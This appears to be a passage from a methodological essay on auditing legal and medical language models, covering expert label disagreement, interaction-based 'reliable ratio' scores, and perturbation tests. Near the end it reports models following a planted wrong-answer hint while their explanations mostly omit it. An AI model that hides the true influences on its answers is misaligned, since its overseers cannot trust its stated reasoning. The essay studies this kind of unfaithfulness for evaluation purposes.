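Low agreement can come from vague instructions or from data that lack the answer, and replacing annotators fixes neither problem. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

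Using stricter guidelines to reduce subjectivity requires care in an audit. If two competent lawyers disagree about the law, a stricter guideline will make them give the same label without changing either lawyer's view, and the data will no longer show their disagreement. That is acceptable if the auditor cites a legal authority for the rule, but otherwise the rule is the auditor's own opinion.

Asking the same lawyers to label the same phrases again some weeks later helps to separate slips from considered views, since lawyers should repeat a considered view but will usually not repeat a slip. Suppose that lawyers repeat their own labels on 95% of phrases but match each other on only 70%. If random slips around a shared view were the only cause, both figures would be about 95%, so most of the disagreement must come from stable differences between lawyers. If they repeated their own labels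 on only 72% of phrases, slips or a vague rule could explain nearly all the disagreement between them.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same labels when they repeat the task. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that did so among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. There is also no agreed waiting time before relabelling. The lawyers will remember their answers after a day, but after a year their views may have changed. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a study of sentences from vendors' offers, included the check by having each expert label 62 items twice. Agreement between experts depended heavily on which two were compared, and the study presents this as a sign that several readings were defensible. For the 100-case audit proposed earlier, having each lawyer relabel five cases would give 50 repeated phrases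 per person.

### Two experts on human rights cases

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how lawyers disagree about which text is relevant. Its dataset, RaVE, contains annotations by two specialists in European human rights law. One was a postdoctoral researcher who had worked at the European Court of Human Rights, including as a case lawyer. The other was a visiting professor of law who had spent three months there as a trainee.

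The two experts practised on ten cases and then worked on 40 others. They read the facts, learned which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant said the state had violated, predicted the outcome for each article and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs. Xu and colleagues had the experts predict the outcome rather than justify a given verdict because an expert who disagrees with the verdict may highlight text differently.

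Agreement on individual words averaged a kappa of 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, with only 13 of the 76 pairs above 0.4. The first expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the second 373, in cases that averaged 2,764 words. With those averages, a kappa of 0.24 means the first expert marked roughly 41% of the words that the second did, compared with 18% by chance.

The experts were experienced and had helped to write their own guidelines, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. Some of it may come from the marking rules rather than the law. If a judgment repeated a fact only to show that something happened regularly, the guidelines told the experts to mark one mention. Two experts could therefore pick the same fact but mark different mentions, and their marked words would not overlap. The legal audit avoids this problem by giving everyone the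 same ten phrases.

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes of disagreement into two groups. The first concerns the data. The law may allow several interpretations, the court's summary of the facts may be unclear, or the annotators may lack information about the complaint. The second group covers annotators' possible slips, differing opinions and changes of mind, along with possible changes in the case law. The researchers then looked for measurable signs of some of these causes and compared agreement with and without each sign.

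Missing information about the complaint had the clearest association with disagreement. The court's database often leaves out an applicant's secondary complaints. The researchers restored them by hand, but the experts still did not know which complaints were secondary. The experts also had trouble with Article 6, on fair trials, because it has many parts and nobody told them which part was at issue. Mean kappa was 0.15 or lower for each of these two groups of pairs, and 0.26 or higher for the remaining pairs. Cases with longer statements of facts, measured in paragraphs, also tended to have lower agreement.

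The researchers expected experts to disagree more on cases that had divided the judges, but agreement was higher on those cases (mean kappa 0.344) than on the rest (0.218). They suggest that later rulings had settled the law by the time the experts read the cases, but they did not test this. An equally simple explanation is that a divided court draws attention to a few decisive facts.

The paper is inconsistent about one of its more surprising findings. It reports that experts agreed more on which text to highlight when they predicted different outcomes (mean kappa 0.341) than when they predicted the same outcome (0.225). But according to its description of the coding, the higher value belongs to the pairs who predicted the same outcome, which would be unsurprising. Until somebody checks the data, this result is poor evidence that lawyers pick the same facts and draw opposite conclusions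 from them.

These comparisons are associations among 76 pairs from 40 cases, and a difficult case can contribute several pairs. With only two experts, one expert's personal habit would also look like a property of the law. An auditor who gets a low kappa should still first check whether the annotators knew exactly which question to answer, because the experts themselves asked for more precise information about the complaints.

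The experts' agreement with each other can also serve as a standard for judging models. Xu and colleagues compared the words that influenced six models with the words each expert had marked. Kappa was at most 0.12 with the first expert and 0.10 with the second. Kappa between the experts was only 0.24, so the models fell less far short of this standard than of perfect agreement. Giving the models the text of the article improved their predictions considerably but barely changed their agreement with the experts.

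Some more recent work has used only one judge. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts develop guidelines over twelve pilot decisions, but only one expert evaluated the extracts for the ten test cases. The expert found that the extracts neither supported the outcome nor sufficed to decide it in nine of the ten cases for one technique and in seven for the other. Many extracts were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", so a second lawyer would probably have rejected them too. The paper gives confidence intervals for agreement between language models and this expert, but they account only for the choice of documents, not for the choice of lawyer.

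### Keeping the disagreement or settling it

If competent people still disagree after the auditor has fixed the question, the auditor can keep all their labels or choose one. Plank (2022), who also worked on the human rights study, argues for keeping them all in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. A single correct label makes sense when the question is whether an image contains a bird, but much less when it is whether a comment is toxic. In Plank's view, a majority vote on the second kind of question discards information about the question.

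She distinguishes variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but concedes that the two are hard to tell apart. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to compare a model's output with the whole distribution of human answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) goes further and treats each annotator's way of explaining labels as a lasting personal pattern that a model can learn.

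A single standard is useful in an audit because the auditor has to say whether a model relied on improper grounds, and the developer has to know what to fix. If a phrase counts as legitimate whenever some lawyer accepts it, a large enough panel will excuse almost anything. With 16 annotators who each independently accept a forbidden phrase by mistake 5% of the time, at least one will accept it in 56% of cases. Courts and legislatures also have the authority to settle legal questions, even for lawyers who disagree, whereas no one has similar authority over whether a comment is toxic.

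*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* reports a kappa of 0.17 and recommends fewer labels, criteria that annotators can check, and a measured level of human agreement before anyone scores a judge, human or model, against the labels. This stricter standard would keep an auditor from penalizing a model for not matching labels that people disagree on. But a minimum kappa can also tempt a team to drop contested cases or simplify its labels until it passes. Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had needed one final label for material they believed was truly ambiguous.

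The strongest argument against requiring a single standard is that legal authority settles only some questions. The European Convention is deliberately abstract, and Xu and colleagues note that it often allows more than one way to justify an outcome. A majority of 16 lawyers cannot settle a question that no authority has decided.

Each side is right about some disputes. The question of who held the shovel has one answer in the text, and the auditor should correct a lawyer who gets it wrong. If a statute or a binding judgment decides whether a quarrel matters, the auditor should follow it and cite it. For the remaining disputes, the auditor meets both demands by reporting the ratio under each defensible set of labels, as proposed earlier for contested cases. Each result then applies a single standard, and a reader can see whether the model fails under every set of labels or only one.

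### What a disputed label does to the reliable ratio

How much any of this matters depends on the model as well as on the lawyers. Six of the effects that Chen and colleagues publish for SaulLM in the Andy and Bob case are enough to show why. Under the majority's labels, "slightly injured" (0.47), "bit" (0.33) and the OR interaction between them (0.10) are reliable, while "death" (−1.04), "with a shovel" (0.93) and "injuring" (0.19) are not. The reliable ratio for the six is

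$$\frac{0.47 + 0.33 + 0.10}{0.47 + 0.33 + 0.10 + 1.04 + 0.93 + 0.19} = \frac{0.90}{3.06} = 29.4\%$$

This small subset only illustrates the method. Chen and colleagues calculated SaulLM's ratio for the case, 41.5%, from many more effects.

One of the 16 annotators labelled "death" relevant. If all 16 had, the 1.04 would count as reliable and the ratio would be 1.94/3.06, or 63.4%. Changing the label on this one phrase would lead a reader to conclude that SaulLM relied mostly on proper grounds instead of mostly on improper ones. The subset exaggerates the change, because across all the effects displayed for the case, relabelling the single-phrase effect of "death" would raise the ratio from about 43% to 58%.

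The reason is visible in the formula for the ratio under the labels of annotator $j$:

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_S w_S^{(j)}\,|I_S|}{\sum_S |I_S|}$$

Here the sums include both AND and OR interactions, $I_S$ is the effect of the set of phrases $S$, and $w_S^{(j)}$ is the share of that effect that counts as reliable under this annotator's labels. The labels affect only $w_S^{(j)}$, and the model alone determines the strength of each effect, so changing a label moves the ratio in proportion to the strength of the effects it reclassifies.

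The table changes one majority label at a time, from forbidden to relevant or from relevant to irrelevant:

| Phrase | Annotators against the majority | Ratio for the six effects after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "death" | 1 | 63.4% | +34.0 points |
| "with a shovel" | 0 | 59.8% | +30.4 points |
| "slightly injured" | 0 | 12.4% | −17.0 points |
| "bit" | 1 | 17.0% | −12.4 points |
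| "injuring" | 0 | 35.6% | +6.2 points |
| "hit" | 3 | 29.4% | none |

"Hit" was one of the two most disputed phrases in the case, but its label makes no difference here because the phrase appears in none of the six effects. Agreement coefficients make the dispute over "hit" look important because they count every phrase equally, and the 13–3 vote on "hit" lowers them much more than the 15–1 vote on "death". An auditor who has time to discuss only a few phrases should therefore start with those that have both a disputed label and a strong effect. The lawyers who annotate the phrases should not see the effects, so someone else has to draw up that list.

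The auditor can weight each label by its share of the votes instead of using the majority's label. "Death" then counts as 1/16 reliable, "bit" as 15/16, and the OR interaction as the average of its two phrases' shares. The result is 0.941/3.06, or 30.8%. This method uses all the votes, and one dissenting vote hardly changes the result. But it can hide a real split. If eight lawyers had labelled "death" relevant and eight forbidden, the weighted ratio would be about 46%, while nearly every individual lawyer's labels would give either 29.4% or 63.4%.

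Vote shares are also not enough to assess AND interactions. Suppose two annotators each reject a different one of two phrases that everyone else considers relevant. The pair is still reliable under both annotators' labels, because each of them marks one phrase as relevant. If a single annotator rejects both phrases, the pair is unreliable under that person's labels. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to calculate the ratio for each annotator and then average the ratios.

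Chen and colleagues do not publish who cast which vote. If different people cast the dissenting votes on "bit" and "death", the individual ratios for the six effects range from 17.0% to 63.4%, with the other 14 annotators at 29.4%. If one person cast both, that person's ratio is 51.0% and the other 15 are at 29.4%.

The auditor can estimate how much the average depends on who was on the panel by bootstrapping the annotators, as with the cases, and averaging the 16 ratios in each sample. The middle 95% of the averages would run from about 27% to 36% if two people dissented, and from about 29% to 33% if one did. Using the majority's labels in each sample instead would give 29.4% almost every time, because the lone dissenter on "death" would have to be drawn at least eight times out of 16 to produce a tie.

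When resampling annotators for a whole audit, the auditor should keep each annotator's labels on all the cases together, because a lawyer who is strict in one case is probably strict in others. The auditor should also resample the cases and use the same draws for every model being compared. Resampling can show less when the panel is small. Three annotators allow only ten different resamples, so it is more honest to report their three ratios than to calculate an interval from them.

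The published result should give the ratio under the majority's labels, the range of individual ratios, the interval from resampling, and the phrases that would change the ratio most if relabeled. For the six effects, the majority's labels give a ratio of 29.4%, individual ratios range from 17.0% to 63.4%, the resampling interval is 27% to 36%, and relabeling "death" would change the ratio most.

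Resampling annotators can only reproduce labels that at least one of them gave. All 16 annotators labelled "with a shovel" and "injuring" forbidden, so these phrases do not widen the interval. But if Andy and Bob had agreed to attack Charlie, and Andy were legally responsible for Bob's acts, all three forbidden phrases among the six effects would become relevant and the ratio would be 100%. If an auditor sees that a unanimous label depends on an unstated fact, they should also report the ratio under the other assumption, even if no annotator raised it.

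## Testing the audit's verdict against the model's behaviour

When the measured effects conflict with the experts' labels, the model may be relying on improper grounds, the labels may be wrong, or the calculation of those effects may misdescribe the model. Even with perfect labels, a faulty calculation can lead an audit to fail a sound model or pass a bad one. An auditor should therefore check the calculation and also test the verdict without it, by changing the input text and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

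### What the exact match proves

The effects match the model's scores exactly because of algebra, as the proof that Chen and colleagues give makes clear. For any set $T$ of unmasked phrases, the AND effects of all its subsets add up to

$$\sum_{S \subseteq T} I_S^{\text{AND}} = \sum_{L \subseteq T} v_{\text{and}}(x_L) \sum_{m=0}^{|T|-|L|} (-1)^m \binom{|T|-|L|}{m} = v_{\text{and}}(x_T)$$

The inner sum equals $(1-1)^{|T|-|L|}$, which is zero unless $L = T$. Only the $L = T$ term remains, and it is the value that the calculation started from.

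An exact match doesn't show how the model computes its scores. A program that stored SaulLM's score for each masked version of the Andy and Bob case and looked it up would have exactly the same interactions as SaulLM without doing any legal reasoning. Chen and colleagues write that the match only "partially guarantees" that an interaction is a pattern the model uses.

Part of the audit is still valid despite this objection. If masking "with a shovel" lowers the score for a verdict on Andy, the score depends on that phrase, whatever happens inside the model, and Andy has good reason to object. But the scores cannot support claims about how the model works internally, such as the claim that models memorise weapons alongside verdicts.

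### One set of scores, several explanations

Many sets of effects match the scores perfectly, because there are more effects than scores. Ten phrases form 1,023 combinations, each of which can have an AND effect and an OR effect, for a total of 2,046 effects. There are only 1,023 scores to match, excluding the score with everything masked, which serves as the starting point. Chen and colleagues choose a set of effects with the smallest total strength.

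Even this rule can leave a tie. Suppose that two phrases each add 1 to the score independently, so that the score is 0 with neither, 1 with either and 2 with both. Two separate effects of 1 describe these scores, but so do an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1. One phrase alone triggers only the OR effect, and both phrases together trigger both effects. The total strength is 2 either way. If one phrase is relevant, the reliable ratio depends on the description:

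| Description of the same scores | Ratio if the other phrase is irrelevant | Ratio if the other phrase is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate effects | 50% | 50% |
| One AND effect and one OR effect | 75% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues do not report whether repeating the fit from a different starting point gives the same ratio. An auditor should repeat the fit from several starting points and publish the range of ratios.

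A phrase's Shapley value avoids the ambiguity. It is the average change in the score from unmasking the phrase, taken over every order in which one could unmask the ten. It also equals the phrase's total when every effect is divided equally among its phrases:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I_S^{\text{AND}} + I_S^{\text{OR}}}{|S|}$$

In the example, each phrase has a Shapley value of 1 under both descriptions. Chen and colleagues already divide OR effects this way and cite the Shapley value as a precedent. Shapley values don't show which phrases act together, so they should supplement the reliable ratio, not replace it.

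### Gaps in the text

All but one of the 1,024 versions have gaps, and about 83% lack at least four of the ten phrases. One reads something like "Andy ___ Charlie ___ and ___ Charlie, causing Charlie to be ___." People don't normally write sentences like this, so the score may reflect how the model handles damaged text rather than how it judges Andy. Chen and colleagues answer that masking is common practice and that older explanation methods also score many masked versions of short inputs, but common use doesn't make masking harmless.

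The effects also depend on what replaces a masked phrase. An auditor could delete "with a shovel", write "with his fists" instead, or insert a numerical baseline, and the score might change by a different amount each time. Chen and colleagues train their baseline to make the effects sparse, so that as few as possible differ noticeably from zero. They then cite this sparsity as evidence of faithfulness, although some of it comes from the training. Repeating the audit with a different baseline would show how much the reliable ratio depends on the baseline used.

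### Evidence in favour of the interactions

Tuning cannot explain all of the sparsity. If the 1,024 scores were random numbers, almost any way of splitting them into AND and OR effects would leave hundreds of sizeable effects. A sparse result therefore suggests that the score depends on the phrases in a fairly simple way.

Chen and colleagues also rely on an earlier proof that effects must be sparse under certain conditions. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, set these out. Combinations of very many phrases must have no effect, and unmasking more phrases must raise the score on average. The average score must also not collapse when only a few phrases are visible. If $\bar{u}(m)$ is the average rise above the fully masked score with $m$ phrases visible, this last condition requires a positive number $p$ such that

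$$\bar{u}(m') \geq \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^p \bar{u}(m) \quad \text{for } m' < m$$

If $p$ is 2, for example, the versions with five of ten phrases visible must on average keep at least a quarter of the full rise. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the legal cases meet these conditions. An auditor who has the 1,024 scores needs only minutes to check the two conditions that concern averages.

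The number of effects that stand out depends on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues put the share at about 0.5%, or roughly ten of 2,048, while Lou and colleagues usually find 50 to 150 per prompt. A stricter test would hold back 200 of the 1,024 scores, fit a sparse set of effects to the rest and predict the missing ones. This is stricter because algebra does not guarantee that the fit will predict scores left out of it.

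Lou and colleagues, who include a co-author of the legal audit, also looked for interactions that different models share. They gave pairs of open models the same prompts and calculated how ten words affected the same predicted word. They counted an interaction as shared if it stood out in both models and had the same sign. Models had between 2 and 22 shared interactions on average, and between 58 and 78 model-specific ones. But the model-specific effects largely cancelled out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 60.99% to 77.46% of the contribution that remained. The paper describes this range as more than two thirds, but 60.99% is less than that.

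If the interactions were pure artefacts, models with different designs and training data would be unlikely to share the strongest ones. However, two models that give similar scores to the same masked texts will have similar interactions, because these are calculated only from those scores. The shared interactions therefore do not show that the models compute in the same way. The study is also small, using 20 prompts from each of two text collections, and it tested no closed models.

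Two models can share an improper interaction. "Death" lowers the score for the verdict on Andy in both SaulLM and BAI-Law, although Bob caused the death. Chen and colleagues suggest improving models by training two of them to use the same interactions, because reliable patterns are typically consistent across models. But this training would not remove an error that both models make.

### What the ratio counts when effects cancel

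The reliable ratio ignores the signs of effects, so the same ratio can mean different things for models whose effects cancel to different degrees. On the human rights cases, less than 2% of the total strength of Qwen's effects remains after cancellation, compared with about 70% for SaulLM. A reliable ratio of 45% would therefore describe effects that largely determine the score in SaulLM but mostly cancel out in Qwen.

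The combined strength of the effects can be much larger than the network's output. Chen and colleagues also apply their method to a network that detects pedestrians in images. For one image, the 60 strongest effects have a combined strength of about 97, but the network's output is 2.19.

If most of the cancelling effects are noise, as Lou and colleagues suggest, a low reliable ratio may reflect that noise more than improper grounds. An auditor can test this by calculating the ratio separately for interactions that the audited model shares with another model and for those it does not. If the forbidden phrases matter only in the model-specific group, where the effects cancel, the finding is much less alarming.

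### MedPAIR: removing what experts consider irrelevant

Removing sentences from a model's input, unlike masking embeddings, doesn't require access to the model's weights. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentences that medical trainees and language models treated as relevant, then tested what happened when the other sentences were removed. Its 2,000 multiple-choice questions about patients came from four collections: MMLU's precision medicine questions, JAMA Clinical Challenge, MedBullets and MedXpertQA. At least three of 36 physician trainees (medical students or people with higher qualifications) worked on each question. Each trainee answered the question, then labelled every sentence of the patient's case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant.

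Hao and colleagues kept labels only from trainees who had answered correctly, which left 2,918 of 6,224 responses and 1,404 questions. They then excluded 104 questions because every sentence was highly relevant, so the results cover 1,300. Discarding labels from people who misunderstood a case is sensible, but it probably also removed many of the hardest questions.

For three open models, the researchers used ContextCite, a method that traces a model's answer to the input sentences most responsible for it. If the trainees had marked ten sentences as highly relevant, the ten sentences with the highest ContextCite scores received that label too. For GPT-4o, a closed model, they asked the model itself to label the sentences, using the trainees' instructions. The table shows how well each model's highly relevant sentences matched the trainees', and what share of its correct answers became wrong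 after the researchers removed every other sentence:

| Model | Agreement with trainees | Lost on MMLU | Lost on JAMA | Lost on MedBullets | Lost on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 65.9% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 56.2% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 18.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o (own report) | 47.7% | 2.1% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-72B | 44.9% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The agreement figures need a chance baseline, which the paper's main results lack. The cases average about 21 sentences. If the trainees marked ten sentences in such a case, picking ten at random would match 48% of their choices, which is more than Qwen-72B achieved.

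Agreement with the trainees also did not predict how the models behaved. Qwen-14B agreed with them more than Qwen-72B did, but lost a larger share of its correct answers on all four collections. Either Qwen-14B relied more on sentences the trainees had rejected, or ContextCite was inaccurate for at least one of the two models.

Hao and colleagues call the share of lost answers the spurious rate, and treat it as a sign that a model relied on information it shouldn't have used. That reading is too harsh, because they also removed low-relevance sentences, which according to their instructions might help rule out other answers. One of the researchers, a board-certified physician, found that the low-relevance text contained more negative findings, which doctors use to exclude diseases. Chance may also explain some of the losses, since the paper cites research in which accuracy varied by up to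 10% when models received the same prompt repeatedly. Removing the same number of sentences at random would have been a useful comparison.

Shortening the cases raised GPT-4o's accuracy, especially when the trainees chose the sentences to keep. The first row of the next table gives its accuracy on the full text, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The last column weights each collection by its number of questions.

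| Who chose the sentences to keep | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full text) | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% | 60.7% |
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 | +12.3 |
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 | +8.4 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 | +7.9 |
| Llama-70B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 | +5.5 |

According to the paper's text, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, which would be a much larger gain. The 73.0% matches the table, but 39.3% seems to be the share of questions GPT-4o originally got wrong.

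The trainees' choices helped GPT-4o most overall, but nearly all of their advantage over GPT-4o's own choices came from MedXpertQA. Qwen-72B's choices worked almost as well as the trainees' there. Llama-70B's choices matched the trainees' most closely but helped GPT-4o least.

The shortened case may work as a hint to GPT-4o, because the trainees whose labels counted had already found the right answer and kept the sentences that they thought pointed to it. Irrelevant sentences had therefore not necessarily been distracting the model. An auditor who shortens legal cases would face the same problem if the annotators knew the verdict.

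### Changing one phrase at a time

To see whether a phrase influenced the answer, the auditor has to change that phrase and leave the rest of the text alone. Removing many sentences at once does not show which of them did. Under the expert labels, changing a forbidden phrase should not change the answer, but changing a relevant one may.

In the Andy and Bob case, the auditor can test the model without changing the facts by asking what crime Bob committed. Bob killed Charlie with a shovel, so a model that distinguishes the two men's actions should name a form of homicide for him and a lesser offence for Andy. If it answers "Assault" for both, it is probably ignoring who did what. Chen and colleagues report the verdict only for Andy.

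The auditor can then change "with a shovel" to "with a plank", and "death" to "recovery", and ask about Andy each time. The auditor should make these changes separately as well as together, because the individual effects of "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" on SaulLM's score nearly cancel out. An auditor who removed all three at once might see little change and wrongly conclude that Bob's acts don't affect SaulLM's output. If the model outputs probabilities, the auditor should record those too, because a phrase can change the score a lot without changing the answer.

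Replacing a phrase usually produces more natural text than deleting it, but it can introduce new facts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), which uses a language model to retell medical cases in different patients' voices, shows how easily this happens with longer passages. Three models checked 3,000 retellings for added information that could affect the diagnosis or treatment. The strictest model found only eight questions with no such addition in either of two retellings.

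The checkers also sometimes disagreed with one another about whether a retelling contained any such addition. The main checker agreed with the strictest one on 86.8% of the retellings (kappa 0.70) and with the model that had written them on 78.9% (kappa 0.51). In a legal audit, a lawyer should compare both versions and label the new phrase before anyone runs the test. Even "with a plank" could matter if the law treats some weapons as more dangerous than others, though it would not affect a verdict on Andy.

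The test also needs a control, because any edit can change an answer. The auditor can make a similar edit to an irrelevant phrase in the same case, such as replacing "morning" with "evening". Suppose that in an audit of 100 cases, ten answers change only after the forbidden edit and two change only after the irrelevant one. If both kinds of edit were equally likely to change an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If no answers change, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%.

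The results help distinguish the possible causes of a mismatch. In the last check, a new panel of lawyers reviews the label and the reason for it.

| Measured effect of the forbidden phrase | Result of replacing it | New panel's view of the label | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Score or answer changes | Correct | The model relies on an improper ground |
| Strong | Score or answer changes | Wrong | The model relies on a proper ground that the first panel mislabelled |
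| Strong | Nothing changes | Correct | The calculation misdescribes the model, or the replacement has the same effect as the original |
| Weak | Score or answer changes | Correct | The calculation missed an improper influence, or the new phrase has an influence of its own |

If replacing a phrase doesn't change the model's output, the auditor should try a second replacement before concluding that the calculation is wrong, because a model that reacts to any weapon may respond to "plank" just as it does to "shovel".

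### Two medical tests

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used deletion to check the reasons that models give for their answers. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to answer 100 medical exam questions and explain their reasoning. They then replaced one part of the question, which the explanation had cited, with a redaction marker and asked again. About 10% of these removals changed the answer.

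| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy after removals | Damage minus rescue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | −2 points | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | −1 point | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | −5 points | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

Damage is the average share of removals that made a correct answer wrong, and rescue is the share that made a wrong answer correct. Rescue was higher for all three models, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. This cannot be right, because accuracy fell. The two rates have different denominators, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to rescue. Its figures imply that removals made roughly 5% of its correct answers wrong and about a third of its wrong answers correct, which is about five harmed answers and three improved ones for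 every 100 removals.

The researchers also take the low share of changed answers as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But if a patient has four symptoms that all point to the same disease, the diagnosis should not change when one is removed. OR interactions are meant to capture this redundancy. A fairer test would remove all the cited elements together and compare the result with removing the same number of uncited ones.

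*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) examines language models' estimates of psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalisation. It adds details to the input that should not affect the estimates. These details cover 50 features, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate.

A model has a problem if its estimate changes with the patient's eye colour. Other features on the list are less clear-cut, such as relationship status, exercise and skipping breakfast, from which a psychiatrist might learn something about a patient's support at home or state of health. If the estimate changes with these, the label may be wrong rather than the model. The list also mixes political ideology and religion with preferences in music and food. An audit should report the two groups separately, because a hospital may tolerate a little random variation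 from a favourite colour but not a higher risk score for patients with particular political views.

Adding details is convenient because it leaves the original facts in place, but it cannot show whether a model misuses information already in the record, such as another person's acts. To answer the legal audit's central question, an auditor still has to replace phrases or ask about the other defendant.

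### Grading the written reasoning

Experts can also read a model's explanation and judge whether its reasons are sound. This works for closed models such as GPT 5.4, which Raina and colleagues used in their study of human rights cases. It also works for long answers, whereas the legal audit covers only one-word verdicts. A lawyer who reads a full argument can notice a misstated rule or a missing element of the offence, which a calculation on ten phrases would not reveal.

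Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians grade three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians did not know which model had written which answer. They rated each answer's logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential for harm, and flagged invented facts. Ten laypeople rated the same answers for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. The researchers describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by inspection applies to those ratings.

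In another experiment, they added a hint to each exam question, a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for these mentions automatically, so they may have overlooked subtle ones. In the legal audit's terms, the hint is a forbidden phrase with a very strong effect, and a physician who read only the explanation would often see no sign of it.

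Expert labels can connect the grading of the model's written reasoning to the replacement tests. If the reasoning cites Bob's shovel as a ground for convicting Andy, the lawyer can reject that argument without knowing whether it affected the verdict. If the reasoning never mentions the shovel but the verdict changes when the auditor replaces that phrase, the explanation has left out an improper influence. Graders should therefore record which labelled phrases each explanation cites, so that the auditor can compare them with the phrases that change the verdict when replaced.
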